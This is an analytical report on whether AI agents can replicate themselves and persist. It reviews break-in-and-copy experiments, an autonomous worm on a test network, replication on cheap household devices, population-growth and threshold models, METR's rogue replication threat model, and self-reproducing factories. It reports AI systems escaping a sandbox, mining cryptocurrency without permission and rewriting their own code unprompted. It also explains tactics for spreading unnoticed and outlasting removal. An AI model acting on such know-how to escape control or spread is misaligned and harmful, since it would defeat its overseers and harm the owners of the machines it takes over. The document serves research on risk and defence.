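Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not send theirs, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own systems and customers use the models over the internet. The researchers instead gave these agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, and the agents installed that model.

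Opus 4.6's 81 per cent is therefore how often it could set up another company's model on a captured machine. Those copies would be no better at replicating than Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the same target. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which was not part of the test. It might also need much more hardware than Qwen does.

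#### Where the improvement came from

Every generation of Claude found it easy to break in, and nearly all the improvement came afterwards:

| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Full control of the machine | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights moved | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model software started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

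Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but seldom got the copy working. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 could do both. Over these nine months, the models improved mostly at ordinary system administration, such as transferring large files, installing software and fixing errors. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve these skills, which would be hard to hold back without making the models less useful.

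The table also shows that the target was too easy to break into for the test to measure improvement. A model that succeeds in all 36 attempts cannot score higher, even if it gets better at breaking in.

#### Chains of copies

To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved the computer that a Qwen3.5-122B agent had set up and used it to attack a new target with a different weakness, then repeated the process. Excluding refusals, Qwen succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. These are success rates for single steps, not for a whole chain, because each later step began from a success. If the three rates were independent, an unaided chain with one attempt at each step would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

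The researchers also let a chain of copies run without intervening. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and later copies spread from there to Finland and then to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. Each agent passed on the original instructions with the weights, because a copied model with no instructions would do nothing.

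The chain shows that an open model can replicate repeatedly without human help, but one success doesn't show how often it would work. The distances between the machines added little difficulty, because a machine in another country is hardly harder to reach over the internet than one nearby. The researchers had also rented all four machines, made three of them vulnerable and set each one up to find the next.

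Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every hour for ten days, there would be 2^240 of them, more than there are atoms in the Earth. The supply of suitable machines would therefore limit the number of copies. The Qwen models need powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which few computers on the internet have, and the researchers think the main obstacle is probably finding computers with these GPUs that an agent could break into.

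### A worm on an imitation company network

In its test, Palisade always told the agent which machine to attack. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI worm that had to find its own targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one machine with no information about the rest of the network and left it alone for seven days.

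On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. Some runs produced seven generations of copies. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there nearly nine times out of ten, far more often than Palisade's Qwen agents did. One reason is that the worm's task was easier, because a copy did not always have to include the language model. The worm installed the full model on machines with a GPU, but on others it installed only the agent program, which sent its queries to a machine with a GPU. A smart device could therefore spread the worm further without running a model, but it depended on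 captured machines elsewhere. At the start of each run, the model ran only on GPU machines outside the network, which the researchers treated as already captured.

The worm used an unmodified open model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. In earlier studies, researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues argue that small models mostly lack knowledge rather than reasoning ability, and that a good harness can supply that knowledge. Their harness divided the work into small steps, kept a record of what had failed and looked up facts when the model needed them. Their results support this view, but the earlier studies used different tasks, so the comparison is not controlled. If they are right, testing a model with a poor harness can make it look safer than it is.

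In these runs, the worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training. An ordinary worm cannot do this. People stopped earlier worms by repairing the few flaws each one relied on, but a worm that can learn about new flaws would keep spreading among machines whose owners are slow to update them.

The network was much easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, which the researchers call artificial, and no defensive software was running. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The experiment therefore measures how well the worm attacked a variety of vulnerable machines when nobody was trying to stop it.

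Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had expected that they could not trust safeguards inside a machine the worm controlled, so they put the containment in the underlying system, where the worm could not reach it.

### Replication on cheap household devices

GPUs are expensive, and their owners tend to notice when someone else uses them. Zhou and Freeman, both of Anthropic, investigated whether AI could spread on ordinary household electronics. They reported their results on 12 October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The study consists of several separate experiments, which news reports often treated as one.

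#### Getting models to run

In one experiment on unfamiliar hardware, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It installed Llama on machines ranging from a small hobbyist board to a computer with a powerful gaming GPU, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Models of this size can therefore already do much of the work that Opus 4 failed at in Palisade's test, although the tasks were not the same.

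For another experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so the researchers split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, so a task that required 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours. The experiment shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model, but not that the model could have installed itself on them, because the researchers divided it up themselves.

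At this speed, an AI system spread across household devices would no longer think faster than people. It could still spread faster than people respond, although Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with only 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read, and passed six of eight simple checks. But when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command instead of refusing. A version four times larger would not fit in the free memory. This was one evening's test on one device, but it illustrates a difficulty for an AI trying to replicate on such hardware. A model small enough to run well there makes elementary mistakes, while one able to manage a long task has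 to be spread over many devices, where it runs very slowly.

#### The simplified test of spreading

The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices on an isolated network. The researchers planted a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

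GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, because it was too large for the imitation devices. It ran on a separate server and directed the spread of a model with 8 billion parameters. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, because nothing in the experiment showed that the copies could continue without it.

The machines also required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the results as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

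Copies could also benefit from the experience of earlier ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. A population of copies could therefore become more capable without new training.

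#### The dispute over the study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the study showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes him complaining that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, the researchers had told them to spread, and the machines were open to anyone. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology news site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for when models acquire new abilities.

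Kurtzer is right that nothing in the study fully replicated itself, since GLM-5.2 spread a different model. The objection about open machines is also correct, but it matters less because agents in the other experiments did break into machines, although poorly secured ones. The complaint that researchers told the programs to spread is the weakest, because researchers testing a capability have to ask for the behaviour they are measuring. The objection still holds in part, since no study combined breaking in, self-copying and running on cheap devices. The models that broke in and then copied themselves needed GPUs, and the models that ran on cheap devices did not have to break in.

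#### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman base their warning on a forecast for models with up to 30 billion parameters. These models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when stringing them together. If they keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. The researchers call the date a rough estimate.

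Palisade's results make the pace plausible. Qwen3.5-35B took control of its target in 36 per cent of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, is the same size but took control in 81 per cent and produced four working copies. But a small model that equalled GLM-5.2 would still have passed only the simplified test, and it would also have to run on the devices it captured. If each copy needed 15 TV boxes, the model would have to take over and link all 15 before the copy could do anything, and the copy would then work at 18 words a minute. The forecast is therefore more convincing about the models' skill than about when real replicators will appear.

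### What these tests reveal about unprompted replication on defended networks

The tests differ in how the agents gained a machine, what they copied and whether the copies went on to spread:

| Test | How the agent gained a machine | What it copied | Whether copies made more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 and 2025 | Researchers provided it | Its own model | Not shown across several machines |
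| RepliBench, AISI | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Air and colleagues | Broke into a weak target | Qwen copied itself; Claude and GPT copied Qwen | Yes, three steps in a row |
| Guan and colleagues | Found and broke into weak machines | The agent program, plus the model where there was a GPU | Yes, up to seven generations |
| Zhou and Freeman | Machines required no login | A smaller model | Only under the direction of a separate server |

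In the tests of the whole replication process, the agents had a goal or instruction to spread and faced no active defenders. These conditions matter less for a worm that someone releases on purpose, because a criminal can also write the instruction and can choose poorly protected targets. The results from Palisade and Toronto are therefore fairly direct evidence that the basic capability for such a worm exists.

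The test results are much weaker evidence that an AI system would start replicating on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that measured replication capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while its evaluators saw no spontaneous attempts. Capability can evidently grow a great deal without models visibly tending to use it. But evaluators watch models for limited periods, and a model with no reason to replicate during a test might have one during a long project. Other researchers have provoked attempts by giving models such reasons.

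These tests cannot show how much stronger defences would change the results. Opus 4.6 took control of Palisade's easy target in 97 per cent of runs and then set up a working copy in 83 per cent of those, for an overall success rate of 81 per cent. If a well-defended machine cut the chance of taking control to 1 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall to about 0.8 per cent. An agent that tried 1,000 such machines would still set up working copies on about eight, but each of the roughly 992 failures might alert someone. Moving the weights could also be discovered, since Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and would take 16 minutes to send even over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second.

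An AI system may still be able to gain control of a well-defended machine. Air and colleagues point to an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The model did not move any weights or make any copies.

The Fudan and Toronto teams both got results from models that others had judged too weak, so a failure in these tests may reflect the harness rather than the model. Failures would otherwise be more informative than successes, because an agent that cannot replicate onto an undefended machine is unlikely to manage it on a defended one. GPT-5 made no working copies in 47 attempts, which is good evidence that it could not have spread by itself in that form.

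A more informative experiment would put defenders on the network with the authority to isolate machines. It would give the agent a long task that extra copies of itself would help with, without mentioning copies in the task. The researchers would separately measure how often the agent tried to replicate, how often it succeeded and how long the defenders took to notice.

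## Whether a population of copies could survive and grow

An AI system that has copied itself once can still be eliminated if people find and delete both copies. To persist, a population of copies must replicate at least as fast as people delete them. The replication experiments provide little evidence about whether this is possible, because they tested whether agents could copy themselves when nobody was deleting the copies.

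### Growth and removal

A population's net growth is its copying rate minus its removal rate. If the number of copies doubles every 3 days when nobody interferes, the copying rate is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231 per day, so 100 copies produce new ones at a rate of about 23 a day. The outcome then depends on how fast people remove them:

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Net growth per day | Result |
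|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | +0.231 | Doubles every 3 days |
| 0.15 | 6.7 days | +0.081 | Doubles about every 8.6 days |
| 0.231 | 4.3 days | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 0.25 | 4 days | −0.019 | Halves about every 37 days |

A population of copies grows if the average copy makes more than one further copy before someone removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to infections. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without catching every copy, but if it is shrinking only slowly, a small drop in their effort is enough to make it grow steadily.

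Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double in a matter of days, which is probably best read as the rate of copying before people remove any. If the doubling time is three days, people would have to remove the average copy within about four days of its arrival to stop the population from growing. Companies take a median of ten days just to detect an intrusion, and few households ever inspect a TV box. If the doubling time is two weeks, people would have about 20 days, which is much more manageable.

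A population that grows on average can still die out early by chance. With a copying rate of 0.231 and a removal rate of 0.15, the descendants of a single copy have about a 65 per cent chance of dying out. For ten independent copies, the chance is only about 1 per cent. It is therefore especially valuable to find an outbreak while it is tiny, which is impossible if a criminal releases a worm on hundreds of machines at once.

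A copy spread over several devices is also more fragile than a copy on one device. If a model needs 15 TV boxes and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of being unplugged, the chance that at least one is unplugged is 14 per cent per day. The copy would therefore need spare boxes to last long.

### METR's rogue replication model

In 2024 METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, an account of how AI agents that no human controls might support themselves and multiply. It assumes that such agents are already loose, for example because someone stole a model's weights or released an agent on purpose. They then have to do three things:

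- Earn an income: METR's main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this criminal market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
- Obtain computing power: the agents spend the money on renting or buying GPUs, or steal access to them.
- Resist shutdown: they divide themselves among many small, hidden groups of machines, so that finding one does not reveal the rest.

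METR found no decisive barrier to agents growing in this way to the point where they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It thought authorities would struggle to find most of the hidden machines if the agents took care to stay anonymous.

The absence of a decisive barrier does not make success likely, since the agents would have to keep doing all three things at once. Banks can freeze their payments and cloud companies can close their accounts. Renting GPUs is also expensive at scale. Air and colleagues put the price of the single GPU needed to run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A population that started with one copy and doubled every three days would have about 1,000 copies after a month and would owe roughly $25,000 to $49,000 a day. Income from fraud is unlikely to keep doubling every three days for long, so a population that pays for its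 GPUs would probably run short of money before it ran short of GPUs to rent. Copies running on hardware they had hijacked would avoid the bill, but the owner would have a reason to look for them.

There is some evidence for individual steps. In a December 2025 study mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A 2026 METR report, summarised by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, found that models could start small rogue deployments inside AI companies but were still bad at key parts of the task.

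### A threshold for populations that cooperate

The arithmetic so far assumes that a copy's chance of replicating does not depend on how many other copies there are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examined what happens if copies help one another, an idea borrowed from animal ecology. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Some species die out when their numbers fall below a certain level because too few animals are left to cooperate, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

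Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it can help to add more members. During each round of attempts, the population loses a fraction μ of its N members. A success adds an average of κ new members for each one involved. If every member works alone and succeeds with probability q, the expected change per round is

N(κq − μ)

This is positive only if q is greater than μ/κ. The size of the population makes no difference, because gains and losses rise in proportion to it. If the members instead make one joint attempt per round, its chance of success p(N) rises with their number:

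p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of known size, N_ref, and β measures how much extra members help. The formula comes from treating a break-in as a search through branching possibilities, which a larger group can explore further. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, written p_crit. This happens at a critical size of

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

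Populations below a threshold size shrink and those above it grow, even if the agents in the larger population are no more capable individually. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, a 20 per cent success rate is needed to break even, and β is 0.035, which puts the threshold at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that a population of any size was safe.

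The figure of 463 is an illustration and changes greatly with the inputs. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the two cases below that involve coordination costs, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15 per cent of the time | About 90 |
| Defenders remove a quarter more copies per round | About 2,900 |
| Defenders remove twice as many copies per round | About 1.7 million |
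| Coordination costs make each extra agent less useful | About 1,714 |
| Extra agents eventually get in one another's way | Growth only between about 761 and 2,610 |

Doubling the removal rate raises the threshold more than 3,000-fold, because extra agents help so little in this example that even a slightly harder target requires vastly more of them. This is encouraging for defenders, but a modest improvement in the agents cuts the threshold to a fifth of its previous value. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the threshold for every new generation of models.

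The model depends on some assumptions that favour growth. It assumes that computers never become scarce, that a large population is no more likely to attract attention than a small one and, most importantly, that a successful joint attempt lets every member add copies. The last assumption might be true if the agents stole a password that opened a whole cloud service. But if each success yielded 50 machines however many agents took part, the population could gain at most 50 members per round, while its losses would keep rising as it grew. If it lost 10 per cent of its members each round, it could not sustain more than 500.

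Copies could realistically cooperate. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned about vulnerabilities on a message board they created inside the company's own systems. How much adding agents helps is far less certain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. Many other curves would fit three points, and the test did not require agents to set up new ones. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in any test for which it has published security results. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near takeoff, but they recommend testing larger groups in controlled conditions before anyone deploys them.

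### How easily defenders could find the copies

Several security experts think the danger is overstated. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly" and that a company with even moderate monitoring would be much harder to attack. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that O'Reilly also compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos cannot currently replicate because it needs too much hardware. Watkins is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

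These objections are strong for large models on well-run networks but weaker for small models. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, have copied themselves in tests where they already had access to the target. The 1-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran at home was a file of only 768 megabytes, less than a hundredth the size of the weights in Palisade's main test, though it was far less capable.

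An agent also doesn't have to send the weights itself. In some of Palisade's runs, agents chose to download them to the captured machine from Hugging Face, although Air and colleagues had not suggested it. AI developers do this every day, so even such a large download may not seem odd to someone monitoring the network if the machine is used for AI work. It should seem odd to them on an office computer or a smart oven.

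An agent might be able to copy itself without moving model weights. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* describes agents whose identity consists of about 50 kilobytes of text, including their instructions and memories. Such an agent can copy the text to a new machine and send its queries to a commercial model over the internet. This answers the objection about file size, but the company that runs the model can stop the agent by closing its account. Few companies offer models capable enough for this, so they could do a lot to stop such agents if they recognised them. An agent that could switch to an open-weight model on captured hardware would escape this control but face the hardware problem again.

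Failed attacks also give defenders warning, but they do not necessarily stop a population of copies. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, discusses an AI worm that was resilient as a whole even though its full attack succeeded only about 37 per cent of the time. At that rate, five independent attempts have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Clark expects people to release defensive agents that hunt hostile ones. That would raise the rate at which copies are removed, which matters more than making any single machine impossible to enter.

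### Lessons from earlier worms

The Conficker worm shows that an unwanted population of copies can last for years. It began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and within months it was on millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them, which largely cut the worm off from its makers, who later abandoned it. Six years after that, nearly a million machines were still infected.

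Estimates of Conficker's peak vary widely. If it was about 6 million computers, the population halved roughly every 2.3 years, which is a net removal rate of about 0.0008 per day. Stopping a population that doubles every three days would take a removal rate almost 300 times higher, and a higher estimate of the peak would not change that ratio much. The comparison somewhat understates what defenders could do, because Conficker did no obvious harm on most machines, so their owners had little reason to act. An AI model that made a device slow and hot would be easier to notice. Still, Conficker's slow decline gives little reason to expect that people would clean up cheap household devices within days.

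The coalition's method would also work less well against AI. Conficker was dangerous mainly because its makers could send it new orders, so cutting them off removed most of the danger. An AI copy that carries its own model can decide what to do next without contacting anyone.

Other worms did enormous damage without lasting long. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, both in 2017. A researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread on its first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The worm's makers had left in this central off switch by mistake, so future worms may not have one.

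Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns that people may soon be unable to shut down an AI that has spread to thousands of computers. Cutting the electricity to a whole region would endanger patients and interrupt water supplies, and copies saved on a device's storage could start again when the power returned. It would be more practical to repair the security flaws, have internet providers isolate infected devices, and replace devices that nobody can repair. These measures need the cooperation of device makers, many of whom never update their cheapest products. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

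### How AI companies treat replication

Despite such warnings, Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety rules than they once did, as Air and colleagues documented. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, at first required a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3, for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the "tracked" to the "research" category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so the capability no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

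The companies' reasons depend partly on what they use thresholds for. When Anthropic introduced its checkpoint, it said that reaching the checkpoint would prompt further tests and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically trigger stricter rules. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It uses its research category for capabilities that do not yet meet those criteria.

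There is a reasonable case for the companies' decision to relax their rules on self-replication, because the ability to install software on another computer is a poor measure of danger. A model can have that ability without being able to earn money, hide or outpace removal. But the companies relaxed their rules while replication scores were rising quickly, and they could have replaced a threshold that was too crude with a better one, such as the ability to sustain a population against active defenders. Even a strict rule would bind only the company that adopted it, and the models that copied their own weights in Palisade's tests were open ones that anyone can download.

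### From occupying computers to controlling an environment

A large population of copies might still have little power. If a million TV boxes, in groups of 15, ran the 26-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested, there would be about 67,000 copies. Together they would write about 26,000 tokens a second, as much as about 260 ordinary sessions with a commercial model at 100 tokens a second each. They could send a great deal of fraudulent email, but they would have less capacity for thought than a medium-sized company can rent.

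A copy running on a device does not necessarily control anything important. On a TV box, for example, it could show pictures and send data. To affect a power station or a water system, it would have to reach the computers that operate the machinery, learn how the plant works and get past any physical safety devices. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers, including some in armed forces and hospitals, but its makers did not gain control of what those institutions did. A more capable AI could make better use of such access, and it might need only one badly protected plant to cause a disaster. Having more copies would then help mostly by giving the AI more chances to find that plant.

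Holding on to an environment is harder than damaging it. An AI population that wrecked the power grid would shut down most of its copies, and every device it occupied would eventually wear out. Unless it could build and repair hardware itself, it would last only as long as people kept making computers for it to infect.

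## Whether machines could build and maintain their own industry

A population of AI systems could outlast the computers that people make only if it had machines that could make more machines, including the chips that AI runs on and the power stations that supply their electricity. This is the premise of self-sufficiency, on which Tallinn's "self-sustaining AI" depends. The theory behind it dates from the 1940s and is sound, but the engineering is much harder because a modern machine contains parts from thousands of specialised factories.

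### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Self-reproduction by machines once looked logically impossible. A machine that builds another must contain a description of it, so a machine that builds a copy of itself would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Machines also seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe is more complicated than the parts it cuts.

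The mathematician John von Neumann solved both problems in lectures he gave in 1949, which appeared after his death in von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. The machine has four components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the loose parts.
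- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, runs the copier and then the constructor, attaches a description to the new machine and releases it.
- The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

Suppose the description is of A, B and C themselves. The machine is then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it produces another machine of exactly the same form. If the copier makes one extra description for the parent to keep, the process ends with two complete machines, and each can repeat it. No endless regress arises because the machine uses the description in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

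Von Neumann also showed that such a machine can make things other than copies of itself. If the description includes some further device D, every copy comes with a D. A random change in the part of the description that covers D passes to all later generations, while a change affecting A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. He suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity, probably in the millions of parts, can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones.

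This proof removes the logical objection but leaves most of the practical ones. The machine is supplied with ready-made parts, and von Neumann postponed the question of energy. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, finds no means of self-repair in the design. Von Neumann acknowledged that taking the parts for granted throws away half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half".

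### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory on the Moon that could copy itself from raw soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed". Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor, mining robots would dig, and a chemical plant would separate out the useful elements. Other machines would cast and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. Each working year, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a second factory.

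The team estimated that the equipment would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and use 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so a 100-tonne seed seemed feasible. But the team assumed a one-year copying time because it seemed reasonable, and described its own figures as crude.

Its growth forecasts also depend heavily on whether the factories cooperate. If each factory builds its own copy, output reaches 13 million tonnes a year after 18 working years. If all the existing factories work together on each new one, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about eight, and output reaches about 4 billion tonnes a year. That is some 280 times higher, and was roughly the industrial output of the whole world. In its table, the team also allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night.

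Freitas and Gilbreath describe a programme for building up to such a factory on Earth in four phases:

- Phase A: a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must then do the same.
- Phase B: the robot also makes other useful products.
- Phase C: it receives only bars, sheets and ingots of metal, and makes the parts itself.
- Phase D: it starts from natural ores and soil.

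No one has publicly demonstrated phase C or D for a complete machine. The nearest popular example is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts. Its owner still has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2017) proposed a later plan that is less demanding at the start, landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the equipment remotely, and at first it would make only some of its own parts. Each generation of machines would make a larger share, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. The evidence for the plan is a simple model, but the plan is realistic in assuming that an industry can grow for a long time before it is independent.

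### Why the last few per cent matter

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. A system with 100 per cent closure can reproduce without deliveries. If it depends on people for energy or for control of its operations, they can still stop it by withdrawing that support.

Studies of space manufacturing that the NASA team reviewed put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The rest were "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are needed only in small amounts but are essential and hard to make.

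Closing the gap is difficult because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making every two kinds requires, on average, one new kind. The factory then needs another 500 kinds, then 250, then 125, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If every ten kinds require nine new ones, the total is 10,000. If every ten require ten or more, the list never ends. The world economy makes all its own machines, so a finite list exists. But the NASA team concluded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

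Supplying raw materials gets harder in a similar way. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A product mix like that of US industry, with 84 chemical elements, would need 2,984 kilograms, while the team's own factory, designed around 18 elements, would need 45. In every case, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, and it would process nearly all the additional soil to get the remaining rare elements. A designer can therefore make self-sufficiency far easier by giving up some materials that ordinary industry uses.

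Vitamin parts, which a factory cannot make for itself, limit how fast factories can multiply. Suppose a factory weighs 1,000 tonnes, can copy itself in a year and makes 95 per cent of its own parts by weight. Each copy then needs 50 tonnes of parts from outside. If suppliers deliver 500 tonnes a year, that is enough for ten new factories a year, however many already exist.

| Year | Factories with unlimited deliveries | 95% closure, 500 tonnes a year delivered | 99% closure, 500 tonnes a year delivered |
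|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 56 | 164 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 | 264 |

Growth looks exponential for four years and then becomes linear, after which the factories can multiply only as fast as the suppliers expand. Raising closure to 99 per cent makes the linear growth five times faster but does not restore the doubling.

Wear makes the limit stricter. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that real replicators would age, suffer damage or switch to other work, so they would not go on copying themselves forever. If the outside parts in the example last five years, each factory at 95 per cent closure needs 10 tonnes of replacements a year. Maintaining 50 factories then takes the whole yearly delivery of 500 tonnes and leaves nothing for new ones. If deliveries stop, the factories fail over the next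 five years. A hostile AI could delay this failure but not prevent it by stockpiling parts beforehand, which is practical for chips because they are small.

### Grey goo

A replicator the size of a bacterium might do without outside suppliers by building everything from individual molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler raised this possibility in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete natural ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Others named the scenario grey goo.

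Robert Freitas, who had also worked on the lunar factory, calculated how fast tiny machines could copy themselves by consuming living things. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest such machine would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Starting from one, the replicators could contain as much carbon as all living things in a little over two hours if spreading took no time. Wind would need about a month to carry them around the world from one place, or six hours if they were released at 10,000 sites. A shortage of sulphur might slow some designs by a factor of up to 41.

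Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into replicators would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10^23 joules. If this happened over two hours, the average power released would be nearly 400 times that of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the heat would burn the remaining living matter long before the replicators could convert it all.

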